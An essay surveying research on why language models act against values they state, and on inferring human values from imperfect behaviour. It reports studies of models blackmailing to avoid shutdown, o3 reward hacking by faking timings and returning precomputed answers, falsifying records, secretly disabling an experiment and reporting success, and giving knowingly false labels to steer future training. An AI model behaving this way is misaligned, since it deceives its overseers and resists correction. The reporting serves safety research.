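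Most of the models in these studies were old or small by the end of 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 are several generations behind, and even the strongest models that Wang and colleagues tested (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) no longer lead. The results therefore don't establish that a current model would work out the right button and then press another. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mahajan and colleagues found that more capable models' choices matched their stated values better, but only when the models could give neutral answers about values and had to pick a side in the dilemmas. In ValueActionLens, however, GPT-4o was less consistent than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in most countries.

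### Motivation, or two answers that differ?

Most of these studies compare a model's answers to two kinds of question. Shen and colleagues say they use "values" and "actions" as names for what they measure, without claiming that models resemble people. The answers might differ because of wording, chance or missing context, or because the model's descriptions of itself are inaccurate.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at how well models describe their own priorities. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout simplified medical cases and asked how likely each patient was to be ill and whether to diagnose the illness. They also asked how much worse a missed illness would be than a false alarm. If a model answers that a missed illness would be nine times as bad, it should diagnose the illness whenever it puts the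 probability above 10% (1 ÷ (1 + 9)). If it does so only above 33%, it is acting as though a missed illness were just twice as bad (1 ÷ (1 + 2)).

All the models had trouble stating the trade-off that their decisions implied. This looks like the case of the man with the bad back, who wants a cure less than he judges it to be worth. But a model could lack self-knowledge rather than motivation if it had a stable trade-off and reported it wrongly, as an experienced doctor might.

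*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in games with money at stake. The researchers estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those estimates to predict how the models would play the last round of each game, when they had no future rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the model would earn for itself. Using games is a better test than a questionnaire, but it still compares one set of choices with another.

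*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, work harder for outcomes they rank highly. Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. Its choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94% of new ones on average. The model was then asked to write an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition, and told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

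The judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 8,400 pairs of entries, an advantage of more than about four percentage points over chance is unlikely.

The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a passage urging them to do their best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Calling a model "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", also helped (61.2%). What the prize would pay for also affected the models' entries. When it was something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome attached.

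Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent set of preferences is not evidence that those preferences motivate a model. Their experiment supports this, although the models may not have treated the sponsor as real, and many of the low-ranked outcomes were also good, since they too involved saving lives. Someone who cares more about one charity than another might write an equally good essay for either. But they would probably write a better essay for a charity they cared about than when nothing was at stake, and the models didn't do that either.

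The result with harmful outcomes is harder to interpret. The models may have something like an aversion that motivates them, even though their preferences among good outcomes do not. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to refuse, so a half-hearted entry may be a partial refusal. The instruction to try hard may also have worked because developers train models to do what users ask. If so, the models in this experiment were responding to certain kinds of request as they had been trained to, rather than pursuing the outcomes they ranked highest.

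## Can training make a model act on the values it recognises?

Training seems to have made models respond to certain kinds of request in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, so developers might be able to use it to make a model act on what it recognises as right. They have reason to try, because models have sometimes described an act as wrong or unwanted and then done it anyway.

### Recognising a wrong and going ahead

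In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful action on its own initiative. In the best-known scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads a fictional company's email. It learns that the company is about to shut it down and that Kyle, the person responsible, is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models from many developers sometimes blackmailed the person in Kyle's position, and that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

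*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer report on the same work, includes the reasoning of a model that went ahead with the blackmail. The model wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but decided that serving American interests mattered more. This isn't akrasia on Davidson's definition, because the model judged that blackmail was the better choice. It is more like the planner that is somewhat drawn to the stairs but still blows up the building.

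*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, describes many examples from OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out. It also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user intended.

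METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring program. In one task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. People who tried METR's tasks could earn more by scoring well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

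o3's admission that the user wouldn't want its plan describes the user's wishes. o3 may have treated the task as a game in which loopholes are fair, so its answers don't show that it acted against values of its own. METR's tests gave o3 no reward for scoring well, so METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded.

### How newer models behave

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's test. To look for other failures, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran newer models through new scenarios, 20 times each (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one scenario, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and wants the model to tidy up the records before investors see them. DeepSeek V4 altered or invented records in ways that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In the run the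 researchers describe most fully, GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was covering up fraud. In another run, it recognised that the notice to investors would mislead them and refused to send it.

In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another model and secretly disabled the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run described most fully, it then reported that the experiment had succeeded. Here the model did act on a value it recognised, but by deceiving the people it worked for. The researchers adjusted their scenarios until particular models misbehaved, so these figures don't show which models are worse in general.

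Good results in such tests are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the experiment might be a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to translate a model's internal activity into words, and used it to show that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. Models have also misbehaved outside tests. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

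### Copying good behaviour or learning the reasons for it

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models blackmailed people because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. In their view, a model put in charge of a company's email fell back on its pre-training and continued the scene the way science fiction about AI often does. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

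The researchers then tried to correct Sonnet 4's behaviour with extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
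| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about zero |

To produce the examples with ethical reasoning, the researchers told a model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight. They kept the replies in which it behaved well, but removed this instruction before training Sonnet 4 on them, so Sonnet 4 had to learn to reason this way without being told to. Both sets of examples showed a model resisting temptation, but the set that included its reasons worked far better.

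In the advice examples, the model is in no danger and has nothing to gain. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences act on more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the risks, suggests ways to speed up approval, and says that the engineer's colleagues should help set the limit. After drafting each reply, Claude rewrote it to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out this rewriting, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 19% of the time, so practice in giving advice was not enough alone.

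The researchers also ran a separate automated audit for a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't improve the audit results, but training on advice did. Reasons alone can't explain the difference, since the better set of dilemmas also included reasons. A model that sees thousands of similar traps may learn to recognise that kind of trap, and the advice examples contain no traps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this explanation. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

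Training that changes a model's advice can also change its actions, because the model uses the same network for both. It is still surprising that giving advice helps so much, since nobody would expect Locke's drunkard to stay sober by advising a friend about drink, even though his advice would probably be sensible.

The training may also have changed the model's judgement more than the link between its judgement and its actions. Before training, the model called blackmail a grey area, decided that its goal justified blackmail, and acted on that overall verdict. Afterwards it wrote that coercing Kyle would be "manipulative and unethical", and accepted the shutdown. The model is safer, but the change is like making the planner in the burning building example give more weight to the son's wishes.

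### Teaching a model who it is

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model expects AI systems to be like. They trained it on invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Some stories described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or kept calm in a difficult conversation. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't designed around blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

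A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. The researchers found that models which remembered it better also blackmailed less, and inferred that the models had absorbed some of its content. But training on more documents would probably improve both memory and conduct, so the two could improve together without one depending on the other.

The researchers also found that models gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. This looks like Hare's distinction between a person's own value judgements and judgements in inverted commas. A model may accurately describe what Claude is supposed to value without answering as though those values were its own.

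OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, introduced in December 2024, also teaches a model the reasons for its answers. Developers show the model their safety rules and have it work out how the rules apply to a request. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on its own reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In 2025 OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research used this method to discourage o3 from covert actions, such as hiding what it had done. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. However, the trained model wrote more often that it might be in a test, and such suspicions made it less likely to act covertly. OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment to teach o3 to refuse harmful requests, but o3 still cheated on METR's tasks.

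### Does the training carry over?

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is important evidence because Anthropic trained the models in *Teaching Claude Why*, which had appeared seven months earlier.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure each of these problems, and a model that learns not to deceive people in one test doesn't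 have to generalise very far to avoid deceiving them in another.

The effects of the advice training in *Teaching Claude Why* carried over further, from conversations to agents with tools. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are now old models. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

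### Editing the model's internal state

Engineers might not need to retrain a model that already has the right information inside it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's medical mistakes by changing its internal activity while it answered. They gave 400 short medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model caught 65 of those (45.1%) in its replies.

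The researchers then trained a probe to detect hazards from the model's internal activity. Its AUROC was 98.2%, meaning that it would rate a random hazardous case as more dangerous than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. They describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

That figure is too large. It subtracts the percentage of hazards the model caught from the probe's AUROC, which measures how often the probe ranks a hazardous case above a harmless one, so the difference means little. The probe may also have used clues that have nothing to do with danger. A doctor had invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 83%. The researchers also counted a reply as catching a hazard only if it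 contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". With a better method of scoring the replies, they found that the model caught 72.9% of the hazards. It still missed 39, and the probe's results suggest that the model's internal activity marked at least some of those as dangerous.

The researchers tried several ways to make the model act on this information. They tested the first method in the table on a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through thousands of named medical concepts. The last two rows give results at the greatest strength tested.

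| Change to the internal activity | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Override concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthen 20 features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push layer 22 towards its state in caught cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push layer 23 towards its state in caught cases | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Overriding the hazard concepts worked no better than overriding random ones. Nearly all the concepts were almost inactive, so the model was probably relying on other parts of its network. Strengthening the 20 features had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers undid the change, but it may have been too weak, since strengthening random features had no effect either. Pushing a layer towards its state in cases where the model caught the hazard helped, but at a lower strength it caused as many new misses as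 it fixed.

If the model's reply doesn't depend on the pattern that the probe found, changing that pattern won't change the reply. Byrnes proposes strengthening the connections between a concept and the component that scores plans. This is more ambitious, because it would give the concept a new influence on choices. Basu and colleagues didn't test anything like this. They suggest that retraining might work where temporary changes failed, or that a probe could alert a doctor instead of correcting the model.

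### Training a model to check first

In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) retrained a model to notice faulty questions rather than to follow moral values. In one question, Jake holds 561 club cards and returns 111 to a deck that began with 543 clubs, and the model must work out how many clubs the deck now contains. A standard deck has only 13 clubs. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 95.0% of such questions when asked whether they had a problem, but only 10.8% when just asked for an answer. A hint that something might be wrong raised the latter figure to 40.1%.

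All the test questions were faulty, so a model that found fault with everything would have scored 100%. Qwen's score of 95.0% may therefore overstate how well it can tell bad questions from good ones. But that doesn't explain why it so rarely objected when answering.

To fix this, the researchers collected Qwen's answer to each training question and its separate verdict on whether the question made sense. They trained it on both, starting each with a marker that showed whether the model was answering or checking, so the model had to choose a marker before writing anything else. After training, it objected to 67.8% of the faulty questions without a hint, and its score on a difficult science exam hardly changed (34.2% before and 33.9% after). The improvement didn't depend on a better-informed teacher, since Qwen had learned from its own verdicts.

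This is the clearest example of training that helps a model to use what it already recognises. It works rather like Gollwitzer's implementation intentions, which help people who mean to exercise but don't act when the time comes. The researchers found that when GPT-4 failed, it often started calculating at once or answered the part of the question that made sense. They attributed only about 12% of the failures to a preference for giving a helpful answer over objecting. The comparison with implementation intentions also suggests that a reminder to check may not be enough for a model that has noticed the problem and has a strong reason to carry on, like o3 on METR's tasks.

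### Reasons, practice and competing values

The more successful methods train a model to get from something it recognises to a decision, rather than just to copy the correct decision. Kutasov and colleagues trained models to explain why an action is right, OpenAI trained them to work out which rules apply, and Ahn and colleagues trained them to decide whether a question makes sense before answering it. The best evidence that this matters is that Sonnet 4's misbehaviour fell to 3% when the training included ethical reasoning, compared with 15% without it. That is one comparison on one model, and the training on ethical reasoning didn't carry over to the audit until the researchers used a very different kind of example.

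Some newer Claude models seem to act on their values quite strongly. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label records of another AI that had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train future models not to refuse. It gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time when the prompt said that "compliant" labels would be used to discourage compliance. In one case it wrote that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT" and then answered "compliant".

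Zhou and Ackerman had looked for this kind of influence and found almost none, but the two experiments used different models and tasks. Lynch and colleagues also chose issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Their results still show that a model's concern about an outcome can affect what it does.

But the model acted on that concern by giving a label it knew to be false. It could have declined to answer. When the researchers added an explicit option to decline, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 4.4% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 still did so 16.7% of the time. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Whether or not those methods contributed to the false labels, they haven't reliably taught the models to put honesty ahead of the other values they act on.

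## What can a machine infer about values from behaviour that falls short of them?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote down the values they wanted their models to follow. Developers could instead have a machine infer people's values from their behaviour, so that nobody would have to write a complete list. But people often do things they think are bad for them, so a machine that learned from Locke's drunkard might infer that he needed more drink.

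The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and finding behaviour that scores well. To infer the reward function, the program needs an assumption about how people get from what they value to what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this assumption a behavioural model.

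The most common assumption is that people make mistakes at random, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. The probability that someone chooses action *a* is then

P(a) = e<sup>βQ(a)</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>βQ(b)</sup>

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after doing *a*, and the sum covers every action *b* open to them. The number β measures how reliably they choose. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they nearly always do what is best. Better actions become exponentially more likely, since each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an action by e<sup>β</sup>, or about 2.7 when β is 1.

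Suppose a machine initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities: the drunkard values a sober evening 2 units more than an evening at the tavern, or the reverse. With β at 1, he would go to the tavern 12% of the time if he valued sobriety more and 88% of the time if he valued drink more. Each visit the machine sees multiplies the odds in favour of drink by about 7.4, the ratio of those probabilities before rounding. After ten visits in a row, the odds that he values drink more are nearly 500 million to one.

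Suppose a man drinks in the evening although he judges it better not to. A machine that infers his values from his behaviour will correctly identify his desire for drink as the stronger one at that time, but will mistake it for his judgement of what is best. Observing him for longer only strengthens the mistaken inference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the similar case of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very accurately without identifying what they value.

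### Allowing for temptation

The mistake comes from treating every lapse as random. If a machine's model of human choice included the fact that people tend to give in to whatever is close at hand, the machine could allow for this when inferring their values.

Psychologists often describe the tendency with a formula from James Mazur, which *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* sets out:

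V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, k is how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards, and V is what the reward is worth to them now. The formula describes *hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose k is 0.3 a day, and someone can have a reward of 40 today or a reward of 100 in ten days. The larger reward is worth only 25 to them now (100 ÷ 4), so they take the 40. If both rewards are twenty days further off, the larger is worth 10 (100 ÷ 10) and the smaller about 5.7 (40 ÷ 7), so they plan to wait for the larger one. They will change their mind when the smaller reward is a little over three days away.

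With *exponential discounting*, where V = Ae<sup>−kD</sup>, adding twenty days to both delays can't change which reward is valued more, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

The formula fits the drunkard, who resolves to stay sober while the tavern is some way off but gives in at the usual hour. With the same two rewards and a k of about 0.156, he would change his mind roughly six hours beforehand. With a k below 0.15, he would never change it.

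*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a systematic review, reports that hyperbolic curves consistently fit people's choices between delayed rewards very well, and that discount rates correlate with many kinds of unhealthy behaviour. The correlations don't show that steep discounting causes the behaviour, but the findings make hyperbolic discounting a reasonable bias to build into a model.

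Evans and his colleagues kept the exponential formula for choices, but assumed that the person might discount hyperbolically and have false beliefs. Their program used the person's behaviour to calculate the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error.

In the main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to another branch nearer to where she started. The program infers that either she chooses very erratically or she was tempted. If she was tempted, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not so much more that she could walk past the shop.

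Alice is what economists call *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*: she knows she would give in if she passed the shop, so she takes a longer route to the café. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, the program also allows for the possibility that she was heading there without knowing it was shut.

In another test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a program that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. When the researchers asked 50 people the same question, 54% said the café.

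That is barely more than half, and the margin of error is seven percentage points, so it could easily be an even split. Alice and Beth are also invented, so the experiments can show only that the program reasons as people do, and people might be wrong. The program's explanations matched people's fairly well. When 120 people rated possible explanations after seeing evidence that the person liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

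### When the machine knows the bias

Even with an exact model of how someone discounts the future, a machine may be unable to infer what is good for them. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Each reward counts in full if it comes immediately, half if it comes one step later, and a third if it comes two steps later. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth 1 (−1 − 8 + 10), so a naive person buys the membership. Once he is at the gym, exercising is worth −1 (−16 + 15), so he goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, which is also what someone who thinks exercise is worthless would do.

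They prove that in nearly all environments such behaviour leaves the reward function too uncertain to work out what the person should do if he discounted the future differently. Changing the numbers in their example shows why. Suppose another man enjoys signing up for things but hates being in gyms.

| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying the membership | −1 | 11 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −40 |
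| Reward for going home from the gym | 0 | −24 |
| Reward from the benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the whole plan, as he sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising rather than going home, as he sees it at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the whole plan to someone more patient | 8.9 | −0.7 |

Both men buy the membership and go home. But a more patient person, who gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before, would do best to join and exercise if he had the first man's rewards, and to stay away if he had the second man's. To help them overcome their impatience, a machine would need to know which man it was dealing with. It could find out by offering each a free day pass, which only the first would take.

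A bias can also make someone's values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove this with a choice between an option with some positive value and one worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first option, so their choice doesn't show how much it is worth. Someone who makes random mistakes takes it more often when it is worth more. With β at 1, they take it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% of the time if it is worth 3.

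They also simulated drivers merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way however much he cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. His behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify which of four speed preferences he had, while the far-sighted driver's supplied almost none. In simpler simulations, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tried could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality.

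This works only if the machine has a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had their program wrongly assume that a biased person was making random mistakes, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. The program often did well enough when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. All the people were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the program's answer.

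### Can a machine learn the bias from behaviour too?

A machine might try to infer people's values and biases together, as Evans and his colleagues' program did. But that program considered only the few kinds of bias that the researchers had chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if a machine assumes nothing about which biases people have.

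They describe a person as a reward function *R* together with a *planner*, which turns *R* into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. They assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. It still can't work out *R*, because at least three very different accounts of *R* and the planner fit the behaviour perfectly.

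| Account of the drunkard | Reward for whatever he does | Reward for anything else | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes to the tavern at the usual hour, whatever the rewards |

Every possible reward function is compatible with any behaviour by any agent, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

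When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any account that fits the drunkard into a description of his behaviour, so no such account can be much shorter than the shortest description. But each account in the table can be made from that description by adding its own short instruction, such as "give 1 point for whatever he does". All three are therefore about as simple as any account that fits him can be.

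A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to include details of his biases that his behaviour doesn't settle. For example, people will pay more for something just after thinking of a large number, even an irrelevant one, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's values has to specify how much of what they pay is due to this effect. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that a realistic account must be longer, and call this a conjecture.

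But their result doesn't depend entirely on the conjecture. If we reverse the reward function in any realistic account and have the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest, the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to believe that the drunkard values his health and sometimes fails to protect it, rather than that he wants to ruin it and sometimes fails.

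One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the true account of the drunkard is a single symbol. But they would already have to know which account was true to design that language.

People do work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as reasonable behaviour. A machine would need some of these too, though perhaps not many. If it assumed that people usually do better than chance at getting what they value, it could reject the anti-rational account, but not the rational account, on which the drunkard simply prefers drink.

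### Learning from someone who is still learning

Some behaviour falls short of a person's values only because they haven't yet found out what they like. Someone new to films may watch many westerns before discovering that they prefer thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) worked out what a machine can infer from such a person's behaviour.

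What a machine can infer depends on how the person learns. Suppose we know only that they get better at choosing, so that on average they lose less and less compared with always picking their favourite option. A machine can then learn their favourite by predicting that they like best whatever they chose last. But it can't learn how much they like the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers may find every other film worthless, or may like all films equally and have settled on thrillers by chance. Any prediction about how much they like the other films will be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

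If the person keeps making random mistakes of the kind the exponential formula describes, the machine can learn much more. Suppose someone ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. If β is 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more to them than comedies (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 30), and comedies are worth 1.10 more than westerns (the logarithm of 30 ÷ 10). Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns fast enough, the average error of such estimates shrinks towards zero as the machine sees more choices.

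The guarantee requires the machine to have the correct value of β, and it applies only after the person has tried every option at least once. It also requires the person's errors to fade, but the drunkard's don't, because he already knows what drink does to him and goes to the tavern anyway.

### A good that leaves no trace

In most of these problems, a person's values affect their behaviour, but a bias distorts the effect. Locke's scholar is a harder case because he judges wine to be a great pleasure but has no desire for it, so his judgement doesn't affect what he chooses.

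Imagine a second scholar who thinks wine is worthless and has no desire for it either. If choices depend only on how much people want things, both scholars are equally likely to make any given choice, so observing their choices can't help a machine tell them apart. If the machine starts with even odds on which man it is watching, the odds will still be even after a million evenings.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain why the drunkard neglects his health, but not why the scholar ignores a pleasure he could have tonight. When the wine is on the table, the delay D is 0, so V equals A. If A stands for how good the scholar judges the wine to be, the formula predicts that he will want it as much as he values it.

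A person's choices reveal how strongly he desires a good, but not how much he judges it to be worth. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the drunkard's desire for sobriety equals its judged worth multiplied by his relish for it. If his choices show a desire of 10, he may judge sobriety to be worth 100 with a relish of 0.1, or 20 with a relish of 0.5. The scholar counts none of the wine as part of his happiness, so his desire for it is 0 whether he judges it to be worth 50 or 5,000.

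A single reward function can't represent both attitudes. The man with the bad back judges a treatment that works a quarter of the time to be better than a holiday, but chooses the holiday. The function would match his judgement only if a quarter of the reward for a healthy back were more than the reward for a holiday, and would match his choice only if it were less.

A designer could make the reward function represent a person's judgement, and use the planner to account for his failure to act on it. That treats his weak desire as a bias, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption may be fair for the man with the bad back, but it is more doubtful for the scholar, who may not be making any mistake. The designer could instead keep separate numbers for how much the person values each good and how strongly he desires it, and decide later which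 an AI should serve. Either way, the machine needs evidence about the person's judgement other than his ordinary choices.

### Evidence that could separate judgement from desire

The simplest way to get such evidence is to ask. An interviewer can ask the man with the bad back which option he would take, and then which would be better. The answers may be unreliable, since people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, and people may repeat what others call good. But even unreliable answers provide some evidence of judgement, while ordinary choices provide none if the judgement doesn't affect them.

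The machine should keep an agent's answers separate from its choices. In one game in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, two language models, Muse and Qwen, earned a lot for themselves and left their partners with little, although their answers to questions had pointed to a more balanced result. Combining answers and choices into a single estimate might have hidden this difference.

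People also act to limit their own later choices. Beth goes the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, and a drunkard might give his wages to his sister every morning. Such precautions are better evidence than words because they require effort or sacrifice, and they show that the person ranks the options differently when the temptation is further away. But the scholar has no wish to start drinking, so he has no reason to take precautions that would reveal his values. He might reveal more by what he does for others. If he brings the epicure a good bottle of wine, he probably thinks wine is a real pleasure, though he may only know that his friend likes it.

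A machine could also change the situation and watch what happens. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their choices. If an option succeeds 80% of the time but a person notices only half of the successes, they will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 40% of the time. The researchers prove that nobody can tell the two apart by observation alone.

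They then considered people with *confirmation bias*, who explain away an option's failures when they already believe it is good. If an observer makes the option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to separate the two groups quite clearly. The method doesn't work for the person who misses half the successes, because they recognise every forced failure, just as an unbiased person does.

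Biechy and colleagues think that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive for real users, and that machines should never be allowed to fake results. Their test also looks for mistaken beliefs about what happened, whereas the scholar has no mistaken belief about wine. If a doctor truthfully told him that wine would ease his joints, he might drink it for that reason, which would reveal little about how highly he rates the pleasure.

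The most direct evidence would come from inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob bets as though his is even better, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. In this hand, these opposite motives both lead her to call. But if Alice were a computer program, anyone who could read the code would see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

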